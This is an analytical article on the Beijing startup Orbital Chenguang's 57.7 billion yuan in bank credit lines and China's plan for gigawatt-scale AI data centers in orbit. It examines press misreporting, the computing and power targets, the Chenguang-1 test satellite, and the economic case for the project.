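# Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion bank credit and China's plan for AI data centers in orbit

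## What was announced in April 2026

Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光), registered as Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology Co., Ltd., is a Beijing startup that plans to put AI data centers on satellites. On April 20, 2026, it announced that eight investors had bought shares in it and that 12 Chinese banks had given it "strategic credit lines" totalling 57.7 billion yuan, about $8.4 billion. The company aims to have a computing system in orbit by 2035 that runs on a gigawatt of power, roughly what a very large AI data center site uses on the ground. Nobody has built anything close to that size in space, though SpaceX and Google have projects of their own.

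A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. An orbital data center would do the same work with computers on solar-powered satellites. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI), cites two attractions of the idea, near-continuous solar power and the chance to process data where satellites collect it.

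The second half of that attraction already exists on a small scale as on-orbit processing. A satellite, or another one near it, analyses the data the satellite has collected and sends down only the result. In *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空*, the Chinese technology account 反熵 (2026) gives an example from the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project led by Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research laboratory, that launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025. An AI model on board recognises and classifies gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from deep space. For some tasks it cuts the daily download from several hundred megabytes to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds.

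Orbital Chenguang also wants to process data collected in space, but its larger ambition is to process data from the ground. Its Chinese slogans distinguish between 天数天算, "space data, computed in space", and 地数天算, "ground data, computed in space". The policy term space computing (太空算力) covers both. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) defines it as putting data processing, storage, analysis and decision-making on satellites and space stations. That includes everything from a camera satellite that sorts its own pictures to a gigawatt of servers, so a Chinese headline about progress in space computing may have little to do with data centers.

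The term "orbital data center" is also used loosely. 反熵 finds that China has tested the parts of one but does not yet have a complete one. S&P Global, however, applies the term to a facility that Kepler Communications already operates with 44 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Each gigawatt center in the Beijing plan would have room for about a million GPUs.

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the surface, where most satellites fly. Orbital Chenguang has chosen a dawn-dusk orbit within it, at 700 to 800 kilometers. A satellite there passes close to both poles. The Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the satellite's orbit by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's yearly motion around the Sun. The satellite can therefore follow the line between day and night all year and stay in sunlight except during short eclipses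 in one season.

Reports on the project repeatedly use two units, the gigawatt for power and the PFLOPS for computing speed. A gigawatt is one billion watts. The company's first test satellite, launched on July 24 according to DoNews' *北京发布太空数据中心在轨试验平台* (2026), has a peak power of 6 kilowatts, so a gigawatt is about 167,000 times as much. A PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and an EFLOPS is a thousand times faster. Chinese sources often use TOPS (10^12 operations a second) or POPS (10^15) instead. These figures depend on the precision of the numbers used, because a chip can do many more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones. The Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026) gives the test satellite's speed as 25,000 TOPS at INT4, which means using four-bit numbers. Other reports give the same figure without "INT4", so a reader could easily compare it with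 a figure for 16-bit arithmetic and overestimate the satellite's relative speed.

### The share sale and the credit lines

The share sale was a "Pre-A1" round, an early sale of stock to venture investors. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names all eight buyers: Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital, Kunlun Capital, Inno Angel Fund, Lizhe Fund (砺哲基金), Zhike Industrial Investment (智科产投), Anhui Xinhua Group and the investment arm of the brokerage CSC Financial (中信建投投资). The share sale is the part of the announcement in which investors handed over money, but the company did not disclose how much.

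The 12 banks are the Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China, the Bank of Communications, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, China CITIC Bank, China Merchants Bank, China Minsheng Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank, China Everbright Bank, the Bank of Beijing and the Bank of Hangzhou. The first three are among the few very large banks that the central government controls. Most of the others have state bodies or state companies among their main shareholders. The clearest exception is Minsheng, which private companies founded in the 1990s. An even split would be about 4.8 billion yuan per bank, but China in Space reports only the total, not each bank's share, the interest rates or the terms.

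A credit line is the most a bank says it may lend. It is not the amount a company actually borrows, as Actions Technology (炬芯科技) explained in a routine shareholder notice, *关于向银行申请综合授信额度的公告* (2026). For part of Orbital Chenguang's total, even "credit line" may be an overstatement. According to *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, a June report in the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报), the company had signed strategic credit agreements with banks or obtained letters of intent from them, and the 57.7 billion yuan combines the two. A letter of intent comes before an agreement. How much of the total rests on letters is unknown, and the English-language coverage mostly left out the distinction.

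Other Chinese space companies have similar arrangements. In September, the Agricultural Bank of China, one of the 12 banks, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China signed strategic credit agreements with two firms planning another computing constellation. The agreements are worth 10 billion yuan, with a first installment of 1 billion, according to Hu Shujuan's (胡淑娟) report for Yicai, *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天* (2026).

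### Who stands behind the company

Orbital Chenguang was founded in late 2024 as the first business to come out of the Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology (北京星辰未来空间技术研究院). The Shanghai Securities News lists the institute as the company's "actual controller", the Chinese term for whoever ultimately directs a firm. Zhang Shancong (张善从) heads the institute and is also the company's chairman and chief scientist. He therefore both presents Beijing's plan for space data centers to the public and runs the startup that would borrow money to build them. The newspaper describes the company as still in engineering verification, so the banks were considering a firm that was a year and a half old and had yet to fly a satellite.

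The city government backs the institute, mainly through the Beijing science and technology commission and the administration of Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, which share a leadership. They helped convene the late-2025 meeting where Zhang presented a three-stage plan running to 2035, and their deputy director Gong Weimi (龚维幂) has said the city will increase its support. A year later, another deputy director, Guo Lantao (郭澜涛), told a follow-up meeting that Beijing had made space data centers one of its priorities as a center of science and technology for 2026 to 2030. Zhang Lu (张璐) reported the speech for the Beijing News in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展* (2026).

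The institute had earlier received at least 140 million yuan from the city and the computer maker Lenovo, according to China in Space. The bank credit is about 400 times that minimum. At the end of May 2026, four city funds bought shares in the company itself, including one for artificial intelligence and one for commercial space and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. A third round followed in June, with Baidu's venture arm among the buyers. The Shanghai Securities News gives no amounts for either round. But because the city funds have already spent money, unlike a bank that has only offered a credit line, the May round is better evidence of the city's commitment than anything in the April announcement, even if the sums turn out to be small.

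The institute also leads what it calls an innovation consortium to build the data centers. The consortium began with 24 companies and research groups, had nearly 30 by July 2026, and reached 54 at the meeting on November 27. Its members now include satellite makers, launch companies, ground station operators and prospective users. Joining suggests some interest in the project, but it is not clear that members have to commit much to it.

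TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) concluded from this structure that the company looked like part of "a coordinated national effort". However, the officials mentioned above all work for the city of Beijing. Beijing is an unusually powerful city, and its officials call space data centers national infrastructure, but that doesn't establish what the central ministries have committed to.

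### How the press reported it

Andrew Jones reported the announcement in the SpaceNews article *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines* (April 2026). He cautioned that such credit lines are usually potential financing rather than committed capital.

Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) dropped this caution later the same day. Citing SpaceNews, it reported that the startup had secured "$8.4 billion in financing commitments", which is close to the opposite of what Jones had written. Its next paragraph called the commitments "the funding" and presented them as an example of China injecting state capital into private industry, although a credit line provides no capital until the company draws on it.

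TechRepublic was more careful five days later. It said the credit lines were not "immediately deployable capital", but did so under the subheading "Massive backing means massive priority" and ended by referring to "China's investment". *China's $8.4B Orbital Data Center Push Sets Up Space-Based AI Showdown*, on CarbonCredits.com, mentioned credit lines, then called them "funding" and "one of the largest known investments" in orbital computing, all within its first two sentences. A post on the blog glenrhodes.com, *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines*, began with "China Just Bet $8.4 Billion". It also repeated the SpaceNews headline and added "signaling a new front in the AI compute race".

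Western excitement is at most part of the explanation for this. China in Space, which follows the Chinese industry closely and translated each bank's name, used "Financed" in its headline. An editor's summary above the Shanghai Securities News report counted the bank credit towards a fundraising record.

Later accounts of the announcement mistook permission to borrow for money and, less obviously, 12 banks for China. Much of the talk of a space race assumes that the government decided to spend $8.4 billion. The most the announcement supports is that 12 banks, each making its own offer to a promising local client, have said they may lend a young company up to 57.7 billion yuan, some of them possibly only in letters of intent. Nothing in it shows a decision by the central government, though perhaps state-linked banks would not all have made such offers without some official encouragement.

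### Three views of the project

People who have looked at plans like Orbital Chenguang's have come to three broad views of them.

One argument is that orbit avoids the limits of data centers on the ground. Yu Guobin, a deputy director in the commercial space department of China's defense science administration, told a conference in April that ground sites suffer from high energy use, scarce land and costly cooling, and that space computing is a zero-carbon alternative, Xinhua reported. Zhang Shancong also argues that computing in space would cut emissions and relieve local power grids. The chief executive of the US space company Voyager Technologies made a similar case, telling Semafor that orbital data centers would avoid local opposition, regulatory hurdles and the energy shortage.

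Others expect data centers on the ground to stay cheaper for a long time. The British bank Barclays estimated that a space data center costs three times as much as one on the ground and expected little threat to established operators within ten years, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in June. Sunlight in orbit is free, but the equipment that collects it has to be launched by rocket. Although space is cold, cooling is hard because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it from large panels.

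The third view is that China and the United States are in a race that neither can risk losing. NSDPI expects that keeping an edge in AI will take thousands of gigawatts of power, which would strain grids on the ground, and it sees orbital data centers as a possible strategic alternative. Chen Liguang (陈立光) of Haisong Capital, one of the April investors, called computing on satellites that China itself controls "a key national strategy".

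Someone who believes in the race can accept Barclays' arithmetic and still want to build, since governments often pay extra for strategic goods. The dispute over cost is sharper between those who see orbit as a way to ease demands on the ground and those who expect data centers on the ground to stay cheaper. Much of that dispute is about engineering: whether anyone can power and cool a gigawatt of computing in orbit, what it would cost to launch and assemble, and whether the chips would survive and have enough useful work to do. For the race, the extent of the Chinese state's actual commitment matters more, as does how much of the 57.7 billion yuan Orbital Chenguang could ever borrow.

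## The plan for a gigawatt in orbit by 2035 and the first test satellite

The Astro-future Institute and the Beijing science commission presented the plan behind Orbital Chenguang's fundraising at the meeting of November 27, 2025, five months before the credit lines. According to Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025), they want a centralized system of more than a gigawatt in the dawn-dusk orbit, with three subsystems: satellites to do the computing, relays to carry data between them and the ground, and a ground segment to control it all. Without the relays, a user's connection would keep dropping, because a satellite 700-800 km up circles the Earth in about 100 minutes and stays in view of any one ground station for at most 15 minutes.

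The work has three phases. *Beijing's new frontier for AI computing is 800 kilometers above Earth* (Chen) describes the first, from 2025 to 2027. The institute and its partners are to use a series of test satellites to work out how to power and cool computers in orbit, then launch a first "computing constellation" with a total power of up to 200 kilowatts. This constellation would process data that satellites collect. *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) adds that this phase includes the first relay satellites.

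From 2028 to 2030, the developers plan to learn to assemble large structures in orbit and to build a second constellation, which would receive data from the ground. Yang and Wang report that the developers also want computing in space to cost about as much as in a data center on the ground by the end of this phase. If Barclays is right that it now costs three times as much in space, that goal is ambitious for a three-year phase.

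Batch production of satellites begins only in 2031. Over the following five years, rockets would launch the modules, which would dock to form the site due by 2035, able to train and run advanced AI models. Some headlines gave an earlier date because Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center*, opens with a "space computing center" within five years. This must mean the first two constellations, since the article later gives 2035 for the large data center.

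### The computing targets

Tang also reports computing speed targets of 1,000 PFLOPS within three years and 400,000 PFLOPS by 2030. The article equates the second with the capacity of all the data centers on the ground in China "at present", meaning November 2025. If that were right, the institute would be proposing to build as much computing capacity in orbit in five years as the whole country has on the ground.

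The target of 400 EFLOPS is smaller than China's existing computing capacity for AI. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put this "intelligent" computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025. It had reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 by June. Zhu Yanran (祝嫣然) reported the June figure for Yicai in *事关太空算力，四地倡议共建产业长廊* (2026), citing a speech by the ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong (钟志红).

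Dates explain some of the gap. Zhong said that capacity had grown by 177% in a year, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. Capacity was therefore between 789 and 1,590 EFLOPS when the institute presented its plan, and 400 EFLOPS was between a quarter and a half of that. A writer using a national total from a year or two earlier could have made the comparison in good faith. The ministry's figures also leave out non-AI computing, so the total for "all ground data centers" would be even higher.

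Differences in numerical precision could in principle explain the rest of the discrepancy. Zhong's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). Tang gives PFLOPS without stating the precision, while Chen gives the first target as 1,000 POPS, a unit that also covers operations on low-bit integers. As a rule of thumb, a chip built for both does about four times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. So if the 2030 target is a 4-bit figure, it equals only about 100 EFLOPS on the ministry's scale, and the discrepancy grows. It would shrink if the planners had counted both their target and the national total in 32-bit arithmetic, in which chips do far fewer operations a second.

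The first target suggests that they did the opposite. A constellation that delivers 1,000 POPS from 200 kilowatts performs 5 TOPS per watt. The company's test satellite, Chenguang-1 (辰光一号), performs 25,000 TOPS in 4-bit arithmetic on 6 kilowatts, or about 4.2 TOPS per watt. The ratios are close, so the planners probably had in mind 4-bit operations and a constellation of roughly 33 to 40 such satellites. Forty would reach 1,000 POPS on 240 kilowatts. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same forty would perform perhaps 250 PFLOPS, a quarter of the target as Tang states it.

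The target for 2030 is harder to believe than the first one. At Chenguang-1's efficiency, 400,000 POPS would take 16,000 such satellites and 96 megawatts, even on the generous assumption that these are 4-bit operations. All of those satellites would have to be in orbit before the plan's date for starting batch production. Chips will improve by 2030, but even a tenfold gain would still require 1,600 satellites of this size. Chen gives no computing figure for the second constellation, and neither does Communication World's *Is it trustworthy to use large-scale AI computing power in space?* (2025), which otherwise gives the same details of the first. Perhaps one newspaper reported a speaker's aspiration of 400,000 as a target.

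Whatever its origin, the number has also become less impressive. By MIIT's counts, data centers on the ground added about 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, or about 400 every four months. Zhu reports that Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, has 556 EFLOPS by itself. The city of Beijing has 82, of which it added 22 in those six months, according to the Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026). That addition is 22 times the target for the first constellation, even on the most favorable reading of the target.

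### One gigawatt or sixteen

Reports of the plan differ by a factor of sixteen on how much power the finished system would have. Yang and Wang describe 16 centralized data centers with an estimated total of 16 gigawatts, and SpaceWar repeats both figures. China in Space describes 16 spacecraft linked by lasers, each a "gigawatt-scale" data center. Chen describes several centers of roughly a gigawatt each, without saying how many. Xinhua gives "more than a gigawatt" for the whole system. That figure is compatible with any of these descriptions, but also with a much smaller system in which 16 spacecraft share a single gigawatt, about 62 megawatts each.

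The number of chips helps to decide between them. Xinhua reports that each center could host clusters of "millions of cards", which are circuit boards with an AI processor such as a GPU. A 62-megawatt center could give each of a million cards only 62 watts, while the processors in today's AI data centers draw from several hundred watts to more than a kilowatt. A one-gigawatt center could give each card a kilowatt, which is within that range. So the institute most likely aims to have one gigawatt center by 2035 and sixteen eventually. Yang and Wang give no date by which all sixteen would be running.

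The makeup of each center is less clear. According to Tang, Zhang Shancong told the 2025 meeting that the data center would grow by docking modules in orbit, and that Chenguang-1 would be a standard module for it. He cannot have meant this literally, since Chenguang-1 has only 6 kilowatts. DoNews wrote in November 2026 that the test satellite had shown the feasibility of a "hundred-kilowatt-class" centralized data center. A language model generated that news flash, according to its disclaimer, and the figure may be an error. If the figure does refer to the next size of satellite, a gigawatt would need 10,000 of them.

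The US startup Starcloud proposes a design with far larger pieces. Each container would weigh up to 100 tons, hold about 300 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and supply 40 megawatts of computing, according to *Bridging the future digital divide with space cloud network infrastructure*, slides presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Starcloud sized the container to fill SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket yet flown.

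| Building block | Power of each | Number needed for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite like Chenguang-1 | 6 kW | about 167,000 |
| Satellite of the class DoNews mentions | 100 kW | 10,000 |
| Starcloud's proposed container | 40 MW | 25 |
| One of sixteen spacecraft sharing a gigawatt | 62.5 MW | 16 |
| Center of the size Chen reports | about 1 GW | 1 |

Ten thousand satellites of 100 kilowatts could be mass-produced and fly separately, as internet satellites do now, but they would have to exchange data fast enough to work as one computer. A site of 25 large containers would make communication easier but launch and assembly harder. The institute has mentioned docking, which suggests large structures, and laser links, which would presumably connect one center with the next. It has not publicly settled on how big a module would be or how many would make up a center, so nobody can say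 with much confidence what a gigawatt of capacity would weigh or cost.

### Chenguang-1

At the time of the November 2025 meeting, engineers had finished developing the first test satellite, Xinhua reported, and it was due to launch by the end of the year or early in 2026. "Objectively speaking, its computing capacity is not large," Zhang said, but the project had to take this small step first. By April 2026, when the company announced the credit lines, the launch had slipped to "sometime this year", according to China in Space.

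Chenguang-1 finally launched at 7:33 on the morning of July 24, from the commercial launch zone at Jiuquan in northwestern China. It shared a Lijian-1 (力箭一号), a small rocket made by the company CAS Space, with four other satellites. Orbital Chenguang did the satellite's overall design and the satellite maker Spacety (天仪) built it, according to Fu Yifei's (付毅飞) report for the Science and Technology Daily, *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (2026). One of the other four was also a computing satellite, which Zhejiang Lab and its partners had equipped with Chinese-made GPUs for the Three-Body constellation, Song Jie (宋婕) reported for Yicai in *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨* (2026).

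The satellite weighs about 400 kilograms and carries a server with eight AI cards. Song describes it as a commercial server, so part of the test is whether a type of server designed for use on the ground can survive launch and then run under radiation and in a vacuum, where fans can't cool it. Cheng Bin (程彬), an assistant professor of aerospace at Tsinghua University, told the Beijing Daily that eight cards are far fewer than the thousands or tens of thousands in a data center on the ground, but that they make up its basic unit. He said such a server could run commonly used AI models, hold a fluent conversation, and do work for other satellites as well as its own.

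Its solar cells are the concentrating type, which use mirrors or lenses to focus sunlight onto a smaller area of cell. Space-grade cells are expensive, and a gigawatt would need an enormous number of them, so getting more power from each could save a lot of money. But the panels have to point at the Sun more accurately, and the cells run hotter. The satellite tests whether the panels unfold properly, stay aligned and maintain their output.

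Power then travels from the panels to the server at 270 volts, which Zhang calls the highest voltage on any spacecraft now in orbit, the Beijing News reports. Small satellites commonly use 28 volts. Delivering 6 kilowatts at 28 volts would take a current of more than 200 amperes, compared with 22 at 270 volts. Because losses in a cable rise with the square of the current, the same cable would waste about 90 times as much power at the lower voltage. A large data center in orbit would therefore be hard to run without high voltage. High voltage brings a risk of sparking, because the thin, electrically charged gas around a satellite in low orbit makes it easier for current to jump where it shouldn't.

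A flexible radiator carries heat away from the chips, spreads it over a large surface and emits it as infrared radiation. It is made with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well, and can fold up for launch, unlike a rigid panel of the same size. Zhang says it can shed 500 watts per square meter, so a satellite using its full 6 kilowatts would need about 12 square meters.

Chenguang-1 also carries a small camera that photographs the Earth and supplies the server with pictures to analyze, a laser terminal for fast communication, and an electric thruster for adjusting the orbit. Members of the innovation consortium supplied the terminal and the thruster. The satellite therefore tests most of the parts that one computing satellite would need, but by itself it cannot test the docking or assembly that would turn satellites into a data center.

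If each eight-card server used Chenguang-1's full 6 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run about 167,000 servers with 1.3 million cards in total. More powerful chips need more electricity. Starcloud's figures imply about 133 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, or 15 kilowatts for every eight, so a gigawatt would run about 67,000 eight-chip servers with 530,000 chips in total. The institute's round number of a million cards falls between these estimates and implies 125,000 servers at 8 kilowatts each. All three estimates assume that all the power goes to computing, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower because communications and cooling also need power.

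### What the tests have found so far

After the launch, the institute promised to publish test results in due course, according to the Beijing Daily. The institute announced the first results at the meeting of November 27, 2026. It said the satellite was running stably and had completed its planned tests of the spacecraft, power supply, server and cooling. The satellite had also run six AI models, four specialized and two general, for users including China Mobile's research institute. It is now open to universities, companies and other research bodies as a test platform. Wang Haonan's (王昊男) People's Daily report in early December, *北京发布太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台* (2026), gave the same account and added no measurements.

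That is good news for the project, because a failure of the new solar panels or the radiator would have set it back by a year or more. But engineers could learn little about the quality of the design from the announcement. Its figures are for peak power, computing speed and cooling capacity, much like those on a specification sheet. A data center has to run at full load day and night, so engineers would need to know how long the satellite held 6 kilowatts and how hot the chips became. They would also need to know how often radiation caused errors and how quickly the solar cells and the radiator are wearing out. The accounts of the meeting include none of this, and four months in orbit would be too short to measure the wear anyway.

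The institute also reports that the satellite has trained models in orbit as well as run them, though probably on a much smaller scale than gigawatt data centers on the ground. One of the specialized models, from the Xi'an company Zhongke Tianta (中科天塔), monitors Chenguang-1's health, diagnosing faults and warning of failures. It was designed to keep learning from the satellite's data after launch, according to Li Yuan's (李媛) article for China Science Daily, *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空* (2026). The company had made a lightweight version for the purpose. A model that helps a constellation run with fewer people on the ground would be useful to any operator of thousands of satellites. Eight cards can handle this task, whereas developers train the largest language models on many thousands of chips at once.

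The tests fall well short of proving that a hundred-kilowatt data center is feasible, though DoNews treated them as proof. The satellite has about a seventeenth of that power, and heat and high voltage become harder to manage as a spacecraft grows.

With a year of the first phase left, Chenguang-1 supplies 3% of the 200 kilowatts planned for the first constellation and, in 4-bit arithmetic, 2.5% of the planned computing. The Beijing Youth Daily reports that Cai Yongxiang (蔡永香), an official at the city's science commission, counted 39 satellites in orbit that have some capacity for AI and that Beijing organizations operate or helped to develop. Most of them presumably belong to other projects, and together they would not make up the planned constellation. Zhang has announced work in 2027 on a second-generation test satellite and more research on power, cooling and assembly, as a step towards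 "small-scale" demonstrations. The first constellation will be late unless the institute has dozens of satellites in production that it hasn't mentioned.

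## The case for orbital data centers as its Chinese backers make it

The backers' case for computing in orbit starts with the problems of data centers on the ground. Zhang Shancong argues that these data centers are running into limits of land, energy and cooling, and Cheng Bin told the Beijing Daily that they compete with people for land and water.

Energy is the easiest of these limits to quantify. Chinese data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 18.1% more than the year before, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. Yang Jie (杨洁), who reported the figures in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (2026) for the China Securities Journal, adds that annual use should reach 500 to 700 billion kilowatt-hours by 2030. That would raise average demand from about 22 gigawatts to between 57 and 80.

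One orbital data center of a gigawatt would meet less than 2% of the 2030 demand. All sixteen would meet 20% to 28% of it, but they have no completion date, and demand will probably have grown again by then. Until at least 2035, these figures best fit the claim of Li Jie (李洁) of CAICT, who told Yang that computing in space could "supplement" energy on the ground. Yu Guobin of the defense science administration went further, saying it could resolve the ground's energy and space constraints at the root, as Cui Shuang (崔爽) reported in *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育* (2026). Wang (2026) writes in *AI Explores More Possibilities in Space* that people see it as "the ultimate solution" to the world's shortage of computing.

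### What orbit offers

Zhao Ce (赵策), a deputy head of MIIT's department for information and communication development, told a Beijing conference on April 3, 2026 that space computing has the advantages of real-time processing in orbit, low-cost energy and wide coverage, according to CGTN's *China steps up space computing industry development* (2026). Yu said at the same event that the energy would also be zero-carbon.

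The energy argument is that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit receives perhaps five to eight times as much light over a year as one on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and in that orbit it is rarely interrupted, so the satellite needs a battery only for short eclipses. To run a gigawatt data center day and night, a solar farm on the ground would need several gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last each night. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study from Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, also treats the cost of energy as the main case for orbit.

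The backers' argument is much stronger if power on the ground is unavailable than if it is merely expensive. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.5 yuan each, a plausible price for a large Chinese customer, that would cost about 4.4 billion yuan, or $640 million. Free sunlight saves roughly that much each year for a company that could have bought the electricity. A company that can't get the electricity at all loses everything its chips would have earned, which is far more.

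Yu's zero-carbon claim depends on the same sunlight. It holds for running the data center, but not for building or launching it. Xie Lina, also of CAICT, says in *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026) that computers in space also don't need power-hungry air or water cooling. Cheng calls space a natural "cold store" at −269°C, though the computers would still need radiators to shed their heat.

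Real-time processing addresses a different problem. Satellites collect more data than they can send to the ground. Zhao Kuibo (赵奎博) of the satellite company Jiusheng (九盛卫星) told Yang for an earlier article, *从“天数地算”到“天数天算”* (2025), that a satellite in low orbit typically has four to eight contacts a day with its ground stations, each lasting five to ten minutes. That gives it 20 to 80 minutes a day. A remote-sensing satellite, which photographs or otherwise observes the Earth, can generate 0.1 petabytes a day, according to *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). Sending all of that down in 80 minutes would require a link of nearly 170 gigabits a second. The radio links on such satellites usually carry a few gigabits a second at most.

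Backers often cite a figure of 90% for the resulting waste, but they disagree about what it measures. Yu said that less than 10% of the data is processed in real time, according to Xinhua's *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026). Yang writes that 90% of remote-sensing data has not been put to effective use, while Zhao Kuibo says that more than 90% of images can't reach users as soon as a satellite takes them. In the People's Daily article *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), Tsinghua professor Lu Jianhua (陆建华) says that 90% of remote-sensing satellites are idling in orbit. The bottleneck is real, but the backers seem to be repeating a common industry figure rather than reporting a measurement.

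They also differ on how much time satellites could save. Yu and Xie speak of cutting hours to seconds. Wang Shangguang (王尚广), whose team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications runs a computing constellation, told the People's Daily that it takes a few minutes to get key information to the ground. Waiting minutes instead of hours would still greatly help someone fighting a forest fire.

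Wide coverage could bring computing to places without fiber or mobile masts. Zhou Yuan's (周圆) *将算力“搬”上天，我国加快太空算力产业生态培育* (2026), another Xinhua report, gives self-driving cars and low-flying aircraft as examples, and Yu mentioned shipping, disaster relief and polar expeditions. But this coverage requires many satellites spread around the Earth. A single data center 750 km up has only about 5% of the Earth's surface in view at any moment. It would need relay satellites to reach users elsewhere, and those relays could also connect a ship or an aircraft to a data center on the ground.

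### Processing data from space and serving users on the ground

The backers mix two claims: that satellites should process their data in orbit, and that computers in orbit should serve AI users on the ground. Aili, Choi and colleagues distinguish the problems behind these claims in *The development of carbon-neutral data centres in space* (2025). They write that the growing amount of satellite data creates a need for computing in space, whereas the energy use of AI on Earth creates a need for carbon-neutral computing. A company could do carbon-neutral computing in orbit, but it could also do it beside a wind farm or a nuclear plant.

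| Advantage | For processing data from space | For serving users on the ground | Does a gigawatt site need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time processing | Strong, because it avoids the wait for a download | None, because the data starts on the ground | No |
| Low-cost energy | Weak, because satellites run on sunlight anyway | Strong | Yes |
| Zero-carbon energy | Weak, for the same reason | Strong, if launches don't cancel the gain | Only if customers or governments will pay for it |
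| Less use of land and water | None | Strong where they are scarce | Yes, unless cheap energy is enough by itself |
| Wide coverage | Useful for urgent work in remote places | Useful only to people without a good connection | No |

The case for a gigawatt site therefore depends mainly on the energy argument and on scarcity on the ground. Yet Xinhua, in its account of Yu's speech, calls real-time response and global coverage the "greatest advantages" of space computing over ground-based data centers, and a gigawatt site doesn't need either.

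Processing data from space would take far less power. *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* gives a forecast of more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites in orbit by 2032. Even if 3,000 of them each used 6 kilowatts for computing, the peak power of the Chenguang-1 satellite, they would use 18 megawatts in total, less than 2% of a gigawatt.

In *Seizing Strategic High Ground of Space Computing Power* (2026), a study in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chen Yan, Song Wenbin and Zhang Ping say they want China to build up space computing. They see its core value in serving places without network coverage, processing data that satellites can't easily send down, and handling urgent tasks, rather than in replacing data centers on the ground. These uses don't by themselves justify building a gigawatt of computing capacity in orbit.

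Haisong Capital also bases its case on customers in space, calling orbital computing core infrastructure for other space industries. That is reasonable if those industries grow enormously, since today's satellites could not use a gigawatt of computing capacity.

The backers answer that processing space data leads to processing ground data. Zhang's plan follows that order, and the Shanghai Securities News gives his slogan for the last phase as 天基主算, which means roughly that most computing happens in orbit. He Baohong (何宝宏), CAICT's chief engineer, described the same progression to the People's Daily. A new company in Hefei, Zhongke Xingyun (中科星云), has a similar plan that ends in "parity between space and ground", as Hu Shujuan reported in *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设？* (2026). On this view, satellites that process their own pictures are valuable partly because they teach engineers how to build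 larger systems.

Guo Liang (郭亮), another CAICT engineer, lists what engineers must master at each stage. A single computing satellite needs chips that survive radiation and a way to shed heat in a vacuum. A constellation also needs fast links between satellites, and shared protocols and operating systems. Large computing sites require engineers to launch very heavy loads, then assemble and maintain them in orbit. Engineers who build the early satellites therefore learn things about chips and heat that they would need for a gigawatt site. But an operator could process satellite pictures for decades without learning how to assemble anything in orbit or whether companies on the ground want to rent a computer there.

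### Cheaper rockets and a new customer for them

The long-run case depends on cheaper launches. Sunlight is free, so most of the expense of an orbital data center comes at the start, when the owner pays for the satellites and rockets. If rockets become much cheaper, so does the whole project, whereas the owner of a data center on the ground has to keep paying for electricity. The backers also argue that orbital data centers would help make rockets cheaper.

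Officials at the Beijing science commission told the Beijing Daily they hope a chain of "reusable rockets + space data centers + satellite data applications" (重复使用火箭+太空数据中心+卫星数据应用) will become a self-supporting business. Users would pay for data, the data centers would spend some of that money on launches, and frequent launches would lower the price of the next data center.

The economic reasoning is sound, though limited. A rocket company has to pay for its factory, launch pad and staff no matter how rarely it flies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these cost 2 billion yuan a year and that each flight of a reusable rocket costs another 50 million. With ten flights a year, the company would have to charge 250 million yuan per flight to break even, but with fifty it would have to charge only 90 million. Reuse makes a large customer especially valuable, because a rocket that can fly again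 next month is of little use if nobody has booked the flight.

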